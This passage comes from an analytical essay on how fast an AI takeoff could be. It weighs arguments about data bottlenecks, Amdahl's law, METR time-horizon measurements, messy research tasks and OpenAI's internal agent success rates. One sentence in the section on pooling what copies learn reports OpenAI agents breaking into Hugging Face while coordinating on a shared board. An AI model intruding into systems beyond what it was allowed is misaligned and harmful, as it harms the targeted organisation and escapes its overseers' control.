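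In the most direct answer to the argument from detail, Byrnes says neither people nor other AIs will need to fit AI to each new industry, because a copy of the AI that wants to work in industrial design "can just figure it out", as a person would. Economists expect people to do this work, and many AI researchers expect other AIs to do it.

However, his scenario is not quite fast bootstrapping, because human researchers find the new method and do most of the work. Recursive self-improvement only shortens the last part, and he would call the takeoff sharp even without it. His upper limit of two years is also longer than "months or less".

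The most serious objection in the comments on his post came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argued that somebody will have a weaker version of the method before anyone has the complete one. Because early versions of a technology are usually inefficient, developers will run it on huge clusters of chips, in combination with language models. He expected such a system to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. The leap would then come at the end of a process that was already under way.

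Greenblatt also denied that a simple core must be quick to develop. He said a 30-page guide could explain much of how a modern language model works, but the models still took many years of research. He estimated that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from skilled human play to far beyond the best humans. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with few chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks.

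Another commenter strengthened the objection by arguing that the brain's method may consist of about 20 separate innovations, since evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful. Researchers might find a few, get something promising, and then need a long time to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a partial version would do only what language models can already do, so nobody would find it impressive until it was nearly complete. A reader supported him by pointing out that someone copying a steam engine piece by piece may see no movement until the last piece is in place.

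This reply explains why the final stage might look sudden to outsiders, but not why the work itself would be short. For that, Byrnes relies mainly on his view that no slow bottleneck remains, saying he is "just not seeing what that could be". But an overlooked detail is by definition one that a planner can't see beforehand. In a footnote, he mentions that the obstacle might be 10,000 separate things, which is very close to the sceptics' position, but he answers only by referring back to the simple core.

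The low computing estimate is also doubtful. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that most known ways to learn more from each example use extra computing, for instance to replay old experience or imagine new situations. Its author expects training to need at least a thousand times the computing that the best consumer chip can supply. Byrnes answered that he bases his figure mostly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, not on how little data it needs. In a discussion on Dwarkesh, Patel's site, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted the brain as proof that such efficiency is possible but warned, without giving a calculation, that matching it might take $100 trillion of research. The gap between $100 trillion and 30 person-years shows that the brain's existence is little help in estimating how much research it would take to copy it.

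### Obstacles that fell

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wrote *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* to accompany their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They gave a different reason not to rely on obstacles, which is that researchers had overcome earlier ones. Machines once couldn't recognise pictures, play Go well or hold a conversation. As of July 2025, AI systems still struggled with the long-term planning needed for the video game Pokémon. Yudkowsky and Soares expected this to change too, and by June 2026 leading language models had finished Pokémon Red.

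Their record is a good reason to distrust anyone who concludes from one current failure that AI has reached its limit. But they picked obstacles that had already been overcome, which excluded unsolved problems such as building robots with a plumber's dexterity. After four successes and no failures, the rule for a biased coin gives a rough estimate of 5/6, or 83%, for the chance that the next obstacle will be overcome, but only 33% for the chance that the next ten all will be. Even these estimates are too high, because they treat a selected list as a fair sample.

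The record is least informative about speed. Nineteen years passed between Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 and AlphaGo's at Go, and eight between AlexNet and GPT-3. Yudkowsky and Soares report that effort also rose steeply, with more than twenty times as much private investment in AI in 2025 as in 2012 and six times as many research teams. They don't claim that the remaining obstacles will fall within months, and they say nobody knows how long it would take. The case for fast bootstrapping also requires that AIs doing the research would shorten those intervals from years to weeks, and the history of human research can't show that they would.

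## Whether an AI can learn the details without practice in the world

Machines learned to recognise pictures, hold conversations and play Go from an enormous supply of examples. The photographs and text were already on the internet, and a Go program can generate its own games. Sceptics base a newer form of the objection from detail on this fact. They accept that a machine can learn skills nobody has listed for it, but they doubt that it can quickly get the practice it needs.

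### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives the fullest version of this argument. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, supposes that AI has taken over AI research completely. He still doubts that an AI superhuman in every field would soon follow:

1. It is impossible to get good at most things without practising them.
2. AI companies don't have the data that would let their models practise most things, and usually nobody else has it either.
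3. Simulations can't fill the gap, partly because an AI can't judge success at a task it doesn't yet understand.
4. The practice therefore has to come from putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

The title refers to Goodhart's law, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. An AI improving itself inside a data centre would have little except test scores to judge its progress by, and Reed expects the scores to rise much faster than its ability in the outside world. Software is one of the easier subjects to check, but he points out that on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

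For his second step, Reed says that most writing about a task describes it or gives advice, rather than recording someone doing it. Computer code is the main exception, because a program on the internet is the finished work. He compares training a model on descriptions and advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, teaching AI to program would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most tasks are now in the position programming would have been in.

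This comparison goes too far for office work, because contracts, court filings and emails are part of the work itself, although companies keep most of them private. It fits better for skills that leave little written trace, such as calming an angry customer.

The argument is also weaker against fast bootstrapping than against the idea that AI will soon be good at everything. An AI company constantly writes code and runs experiments, so it gets AI research problems from its own work. Reed grants that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer.

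Reed told Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that missing data would slow the research too, because it depends on skills such as running huge computing clusters and producing chips. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their job aloud, he would expect months of recording before training could start, a failed first attempt, and more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such delays would add several years to a takeoff, but he doesn't show how he gets from months to years.

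### One field at a time

David Hugh-Jones reached a similar view from Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge. In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), on his blog Wyclif's Dust, he predicts slow progress, with fields of expertise "conquered one by one". A lawyer's unspoken skills may not help a doctor, and a town planner in Leeds may have to learn new ones to work in Bristol. Even very clever people need a long time to become good at a new job, so he expects the same of an AI cleverer than any human.

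Some of the industry already works this way. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI models, where one engineer spends about a week building an environment to correct a single observed failure. Many skills are too local to justify a week of work. Patel (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and easy to train for. Patel thought the reply missed the difficulty, because nobody will build a separate training pipeline for each laboratory's way of preparing slides and for every other small task.

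However, a company could train models in many fields at once if it could find enough experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that his work on attacks against AI models needs specialists in finding weaknesses, and that there are few top specialists to hire.

Much also depends on whether training in one field helps in others. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert reports what he called a lucky find: a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made a model better at mathematics and reasoning. By 2026 developers had worked hard to extend such gains beyond tasks that are easy to check, but according to Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, the effort has not brought huge gains so far. Even within software engineering, models that can solve extremely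 hard problems often show worse judgement than an intern. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees and sees plenty of generalisation already, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

### Practice that an AI makes for itself

Believers in a fast takeoff propose to manufacture the missing practice. In mathematics, one round goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes a large number of problems.
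2. It attempts each of them many times.
3. A program checks the answers, which is much easier than finding them.
4. Developers discard the problems that the model always solves or never solves, because training needs a contrast between good and bad attempts.
5. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.
6. The improved model writes harder problems, and the next round begins.

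For skills that involve acting, the model trains in a simulation instead of on written problems. It makes moves in something like a video game and earns points for good outcomes. It can play very fast, which is how AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours.

This method needs an easy way to check attempts. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says that a field must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can start from exactly the same position and try again any number of times.

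| Task | Is there a cheap check? | Can thousands of copies retry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Winning at Go | Yes, the rules decide | Yes |
| Proving a theorem | Yes, if the proof is formal | Yes |
| Adding a feature to a program | Mostly, if the tests are good | Yes, each on its own copy of the code |
| Buying something from a website | Yes | Only on a replica, because the shop blocks mass robots |
| Winning a court case | Only after months or years | No |
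| Winning an election | Only on polling day | No |

The website explains why models had improved much more slowly at using websites than at coding, which had puzzled Patel because it is easy to tell whether an AI has ordered the right item. Developers had to build imitations of Gmail, Slack and other services by hand. He expects AI to take over that work once it programs well enough, which would remove this particular obstacle.

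AI has improved dramatically where both conditions hold. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that leading models could barely solve any problems from a high-school mathematics competition in 2024, but that in the autumn of 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. This success may not extend to other work. According to the essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, AI will plausibly be vastly superhuman at mathematics for several years while still doing worse than people at most white-collar jobs.

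A simulation of a kitchen or a cell lacks whatever its makers overlooked. A robot could practice in a simulated kitchen for a million years and might never learn that hard water wears out washers. Lambert notes that the systems that have gone furthest beyond human ability all trained in environments that consisted entirely of the subject they were learning. He adds that the real world keeps changing, so a deployed system needs more training just to stay as good as it was.

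Reed makes a stronger claim about markets, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He argues that information about what millions of customers want doesn't exist until they choose, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't supply it. Reed may be right about the exact outcome, but a company rarely needs that. A random sample of 1,000 people measures an opinion to within about three percentage points, however large the country is, so an AI would need some contact with customers, but perhaps not millions of them. A survey helps less with overlooked details, because it covers only the questions somebody thought to ask.

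Reed's own example is *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and it is useless by the fifth minute. But a program could play millions of complete games against itself, which Reed can't do. It would be far better prepared than he is, though it might still misjudge how his particular friends bargain.

### What AlphaFold replaced and what it needed

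A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years. AlphaFold 2 can usually predict it within hours, often accurately enough that biologists don't need the experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had solved in half a century.

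DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 of those experimental structures, from a public archive that opened in 1971. Even if each structure had taken only a month, together they would have taken 14,000 years of laboratory work. Experimenters also provided the results for testing predictions. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of a competition had asked teams to predict shapes that laboratories had found but not yet published, so everyone could see which methods worked.

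The program also learned from its own predictions. After a first round of training, it predicted shapes for about 350,000 more proteins. DeepMind kept the high-confidence predictions and trained the program again on these and the real structures. This improved the result, but the program could make good predictions only because it had already learned from experiments.

AlphaFold 2's predictions are less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. It also predicts a single still shape, whereas many proteins change shape as they work, and a doctor can't judge whether a drug is safe from a protein's shape alone. A fast takeoff that relied on similar leaps in other sciences would go quickly where people had already built a comparable archive of data. In other fields, someone would have to collect the data first, though a better learner might need less of it.

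### How much waiting is left

Suppose a share *w* of a project is waiting that nobody can shorten, and everything else runs *s* times faster. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If 20% of the project is waiting and the rest runs 100 times faster, the sum is 1/(0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even an infinitely fast mind could not get beyond 5.

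| Share of waiting | Speedup if the rest runs 100 times faster | Speedup if the rest takes no time | A ten-year project at the first speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 | 25 months |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 7 months |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 2.4 months |

In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, roughly describes an explosion driven by software alone as ten years of progress in six months, a twentyfold speedup. If thinking and coding run 100 times faster, that speedup is possible only if waiting took up at most about 4% of the original ten years. A difference of a few percentage points in that share therefore separates a takeoff of months from one of years, and nobody knows the true share for building a far superhuman AI.

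A better mind could also reduce the waiting. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* that Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament. Testing one a day would take more than four years. A hundred workshops could test them all in 16 days, and a better chemist might have skipped most of the materials.

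Lee raised this difficulty with Nick Bostrom, who had described a superintelligent AI inventing tiny robots. Bostrom answered that a cleverer designer could avoid designs that depend on exact measurements by choosing parts that work despite some uncertainty, like Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them. This could save a lot of time if such a design exists and the designer knows which uncertainties matter. A designer who never thought about heat, for example, might choose bricks that fit perfectly but could melt.

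Choosing experiments well often means waiting for earlier results, which limits how many can run in parallel. Suppose engineers want to find the lowest pressure, from 1 to 1,000 units, at which a valve fails, and each test takes a month. If they always test the middle of the remaining range, they need only ten tests, but each depends on the last, so the search takes ten months. If they buy a thousand valves and test every pressure at once, they finish in one month. With 31 valves at a time, they need two months. In this case, buying more valves saves most of the time, provided that pressure is what makes the valve fail.

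The same reasoning applies to a ten-year project that spends 20% of its time waiting. Suppose those 24 months are taken up by 24 one-month experiments. If a better scientist needs only half of them and can run three at a time, the waiting falls to four months. The other eight years of work, done 100 times faster, add one month, so the project takes five. If each experiment depends on the one before, the scientist can still skip half of them but must run the other 12 one at a time, so the project takes 13 months.

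### Learning more from less

An AI that learned as much from each example as people do would need far less practice. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought told Transformer that matching people's sample efficiency will probably take new kinds of methods, but could happen quickly because the human brain shows it is possible. He argues that if an AI could soon pick up law, video games and drug discovery, it would probably have found a general way of learning, and a small sample of real tasks might be enough to confirm that it worked on other tasks.

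Reed objects that more efficient learning doesn't help when there is no relevant data, and that researchers can't tell which learning method is best without testing it on a varied set of real problems. Lee makes the first point with the example of a physics student who reaches the limits of current knowledge after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 wouldn't make her superhuman, because they contain little that is new. The example is convincing about facts that nobody has recorded, but the student might still combine recorded facts in ways nobody had tried, as AI systems have been doing in mathematics.

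Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers the objection about testing by suggesting that we measure how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also points out that good learning methods tend to work in other domains. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, for example, but it also works well for generating images.

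These tests would show whether an AI learns efficiently from clean evidence. They would be much weaker evidence of how well it learns from a lost court case, where one ambiguous result arrives after a year and nobody can rerun the trial with a different opening statement.

To study where past progress came from, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better text improved pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict words, more than better designs did. That seems to support Reed, who thinks the record of improving learning methods is weak. But the text had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated artificial text. This took no expertise outside machine learning, so an automated researcher might be able to do it entirely within a data centre. The finding covers only pretraining,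 however, and companies still hire specialists to write exercises for the later stages.

Patel had been one of the best-known people arguing that AI must learn on the job. In November 2026 he said he had changed his mind and expected superintelligence by 2030, mainly because of what had happened in mathematics. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, likewise told Patel that he expects data inefficiency to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does all the research. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a software-driven explosion within three years above 50%, while Erdil puts it at 10–20%. Both figures are personal judgements, and no system has yet closed the gap in data efficiency.

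### Pooling what the copies learn

Before he changed his mind, Patel (2025) described another route in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He imagined copies of an AI doing every kind of job and learning as they worked. The copies could merge what they learned, which people can't do, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world. He called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thought it might produce a superintelligence quite rapidly without better algorithms. This could still be a fast takeoff, but it would not be fast bootstrapping, because most of the new input would come from outside the AI.

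Copies of an AI can already share findings in writing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Pathways AI recounts that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a shared board in that incident. Agents that found useful information passed it on, and some became leaders by doing so.

Written notes don't carry every skill, though. Patel compares them to instructions passed along a series of saxophone students, each of whom plays once and then writes notes for the next. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first attempt. Pathways AI reports that AI systems still learn from use mainly through such notes, which software stores and feeds back to the model later, sometimes when they are irrelevant. For a model to acquire the skill itself, developers would have to keep changing its internal numbers as it works. In *8 Predictions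 for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel wrote that merging the changes from many copies into one model may be harder than updating a single copy, but he expected developers to manage it eventually.

He had argued in December 2025 that even then the returns would probably diminish. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. This argument underrates how much extra copies help in finding rare details. If a problem occurs in one job out of 10,000, a thousand copies that do one job each have less than a 10% chance of meeting it. A million copies will meet it about a hundred times in the same period.

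Using many robots at once helps much less with details that appear late. If a new kind of washer fails after three years in hard water, a million robots that each fit one in January will all still record the job as a success in December.

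## How AI systems do on messy tasks

If overlooked detail holds AI back, AI systems should do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. A messy task has unclear goals, hidden constraints, a changing setting or no quick check of success. If this disadvantage is permanent, the gap should persist or widen as the systems improve. METR looked for both effects in 2025, and several groups have since tested AI on work much closer to a real job.

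### How METR computes a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, computed it in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easiest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. The longest took many hours.
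2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the average time of the successful attempts became the task's length. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it.
3. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and a program recorded success or failure.
4. For each model they fitted a curve that gives the chance of success *p* on a task of length *t*.

The curve amounts to

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

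where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. If *β* is 0.86, such a model completes 80% of 22-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks. So a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with anything under two hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

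The horizon doubled about every seven months between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in 2025. It has since grown faster. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

Recent time horizon estimates are very uncertain, because METR can measure a model's horizon reliably only if its test includes tasks that the model usually fails. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts that estimate by 40%. Errors in the measured times for humans to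 complete the tasks may also have inflated the leading models' horizons. METR roughly estimated the correction at 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from zero to 60%.

Doublings of the time horizon may not be equally difficult either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with a 2-minute task as with a 30-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models covered most of that easier range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and o1, at about 40 minutes in December 2024. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length, so later doublings are more comparable.

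### The messiness scores

Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether a task was new, drew on a limited resource or took place in a changing environment. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones, which supports the sceptics. But models improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau on the messier ones.

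The second result matters more for the speed of takeoff. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours on tidy tasks and two hours on messy ones, and both double every seven months. Messy work then stays two doublings, or 14 months, behind, even though the gap in hours keeps growing.

But the comparison covers only slightly messy tasks. They scored about 3 out of 16 for messiness on average and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would score at least 9. Witkin concludes in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost worthless for predicting whether AI will replace office workers. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones: a program can score all of them, no other agents take part, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin goes too far, since a comparison within the tasks still shows whether a little messiness slows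 improvement, though not what a lot of messiness does.

The researchers also read through failed attempts. A GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while the later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Recovering from mistakes is valuable when a plan has many details, as the 200-detail example showed. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, partly because the tasks it still failed were harder.

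In another experiment, which used repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The contractors had to find out which details of the code mattered, which the maintainers already knew. METR's time horizons mostly compare AI with skilled people who are new to the task, so a "two-hour task" might take an insider ten minutes.

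### Passing the tests and being fit to use

In August 2025 METR graded the work of an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks. Reviewers then read its solutions as a maintainer would and found none that a project could accept unchanged. The main function often worked, but the agent had skimped on documentation or tests for the new code, or had not fully followed the project's conventions. The reviewers estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix a solution that had passed the tests.

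In its March 2026 follow-up, METR asked maintainers to judge AI solutions from SWE-bench. They rejected about half, the rate Reed mentions. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives poor code quality and broken conventions as the reasons. Maintainers also rejected some human solutions that their projects had accepted, and METR accounted for this in its estimate.

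These are clear cases of overlooked detail, but they look easy to fix. The agents had one try each, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the work. A project's conventions also apply to every later task, so an agent that learned them once would avoid a whole group of errors.

METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helped people who already knew the details. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

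*METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* lists this slowdown next to six years of exponential growth in time horizons. The contractors' times help explain how both can be true. A developer who knows a project well gains little from an assistant that works like a skilled person new to the project, and loses time checking its output.

METR repeated the trial with newer tools, and in February 2026 it estimated that AI saved the returning developers 18% of their time, with a range from a 38% saving to a 9% loss. The estimated saving for newly recruited developers was only 4%. METR warned that its sample was skewed because many developers didn't submit tasks they refused to do without AI. The true saving may well have been larger. The slowdown of early 2025 had probably disappeared within a year, though METR could not show this conclusively.

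The first trial is also a reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model in 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These employees may be much faster with AI, but developers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell whether it was speeding them up or slowing them down.

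### Two research questions without an answer key

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of very messy work. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. The agents had to answer each question in a paper worthy of a leading conference, and the original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

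Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credits for running the model, further credits for experiments, and open access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their first ideas were close to the ones the authors had pursued. But both papers failed badly, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five weaknesses:

- *Poor judgement of what counts as an answer.* The agents rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and then presented these weak negative results as findings.
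- *Poor use of resources.* They rushed through the early exploration in hours and finished with time to spare and more than half of the model credits unspent.
- *Uncreative responses to criticism.* When AI reviewers found a flaw in the design of the research, the agents added a caveat and carried on.
- *Failure to turn back.* Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that.
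- *Forgotten instructions.* They ignored rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

Most of these are failures to notice that the work has gone wrong or to act on it. Money was not the obstacle. Rerunning one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same weaknesses, so they weren't limited to one model or its tools.

With only two cases, an agent that could succeed at 30% of such questions would still fail both 49% of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months reaching their own answers, so they may have preferred their own approach. This probably made them harsher, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, because AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents also had much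 less time than the graders had taken.

AI-written papers have done better with reviewers who didn't know who wrote them. In 2025, the company Sakana submitted three papers written by its AI system to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues give little weight to such successes, because developers can submit many papers and report only those that do well, and because reviewing is erratic. Two NeurIPS committees given the same papers disagreed about roughly a quarter of them.

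METR has since tested newer models on work that needs judgement (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support Kirgis and colleagues on how capable models are now. But the lack of useful designs doesn't show whether models are improving, since a model can improve a lot before it produces its first useful design.

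### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

AI companies see far more real research tasks than outside evaluators do. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. Ramez Naam, the former Microsoft engineer who had argued in 2014 that self-improvement would meet diminishing returns, used these figures on the blog Noahpinion to estimate an 80% time horizon of roughly 15 minutes. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

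After OpenAI updated its figures in November, Naam put the time horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that the horizons one would expect from METR's tests and the models' general ability scores were too long by a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Naam inferred the 15-minute horizon from OpenAI's data; OpenAI did not announce it. He acknowledged that the comparison is inexact, because METR's task lengths are based on how long the work takes people new to the task, who might need up to ten times as long as an expert. If the difference is tenfold, only about a threefold gap remains at OpenAI.

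An 80% horizon also depends heavily on failures unrelated to task length. If one request in ten is so vague that nobody could fulfil it, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam adjusted his November figure for unclear requests and faulty tools, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

The trend in OpenAI's data varies by task. Between March and October, the agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. In March, they had completed only 23% of tasks half as long, which suggests that the length they could manage at a given modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

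Naam finds much slower growth in the 80% horizon between June and October. Both trends could be real if agents were finishing more long jobs without becoming much more reliable on short ones. That would be a serious weakness in unsupervised work, where small failures add up.

### Messy or merely hard

In OpenAI's results, success rates don't closely track how messy the tasks are. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives the rates for different kinds of work, and Infobae adds the rate for launching training runs.

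| Kind of work at OpenAI | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing software to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents did much better at communication than at writing software, even though developers can test software and communication has no automatic check. This may be partly because a message takes less time to write than a system for serving a model to millions of users. A message may also be easier to get right because it has to satisfy the colleague who reads it, while a program has to work with all the systems around it.

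METR found that even a task with a clear measure of success can be hard for AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six AI models try to beat the March 2026 record, spending up to $10,000 a run. The two best models made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

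Two older models had also appeared to make progress, but their gains turned out to be random variation in the training time. Even with a clear measure, results need careful checking. Few easy improvements remained after dozens of earlier ones, so some of what looks like a penalty for messiness may be the difficulty of improving something that experts have already worked on for years.

### Large jobs that AI has finished

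AI has also completed projects with a great deal of detail. In one, it ported Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript (porting means rewriting a program for a different language or system). Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the port took 11 days. An error in one line per thousand would have left more than 500 faults.

This is strong evidence that a large number of details isn't enough by itself to stop AI from succeeding. It is weaker evidence about overlooked details, because the original program already showed how to handle them, and someone could check the port against it whenever the two behaved differently. Bun's first developers had to discover which odd cases mattered without a program to compare against.

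The mathematical results of 2026 required more discovery. They include Claude and Levent Alpoge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Naam also cites OpenAI's report of an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. A long proof depends on thousands of details, and one wrong step can ruin it. Finding a proof also involves abandoning approaches that don't work, which the agents in the Kirgis study did badly.

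The two kinds of research differ in how clearly failures show. According to thezvi, the Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. A system working in Lean quickly learns when a step fails. Kirgis's agents also received criticism, but as opinions, which they could answer with a caveat.

A proof that Lean accepts is unlikely to contain a faulty step, but people still have to confirm that it proves the actual Riemann hypothesis and adds no assumptions. This is much easier than reading all 76,000 lines. Full acceptance takes longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving each of these two problems, requires publication and then a two-year wait in which mathematicians can find mistakes. The results show that AI can make discoveries in a subject where results can be checked reliably, even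 when the search is very long. People had posed both problems long before, so the results aren't evidence that AI can choose a good question.

### More code than software

If AI writes code faster but struggles with the rest of the work, programmers should produce much more code but only a little more software. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found this pattern. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

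At the top of that range, programmers did 2.8 times as much coding and published 1.3 times as many releases, so each release took about twice as much coding as before. Sceptics can reasonably see this as evidence of a bottleneck, since people still have to decide what to build, check that it works and agree to publish it. But each release might also contain more. Downloads are a poor measure of ability because users have limited attention for new software, however good it is.

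### A lasting limit or a delay

Whether messiness slows takeoff by months or by years depends more on how quickly AI improves at messy work than on how far behind it is now. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If time horizons on real research tasks double every four months, roughly as they have on METR's tests, real work is about 20 months behind the tests. If most of the gap comes from comparing experts with newcomers, the remaining threefold difference is a delay of six to seven months.

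An 80% horizon of a 40-hour week is a little over seven doublings from Naam's 16 minutes, and would take longer to reach if horizons on real work grow more slowly.

| Time for the real-work horizon to double | Time to go from 16 minutes to 40 hours |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.4 years |
| 8 months | 4.8 years |
| 12 months | 7.2 years |

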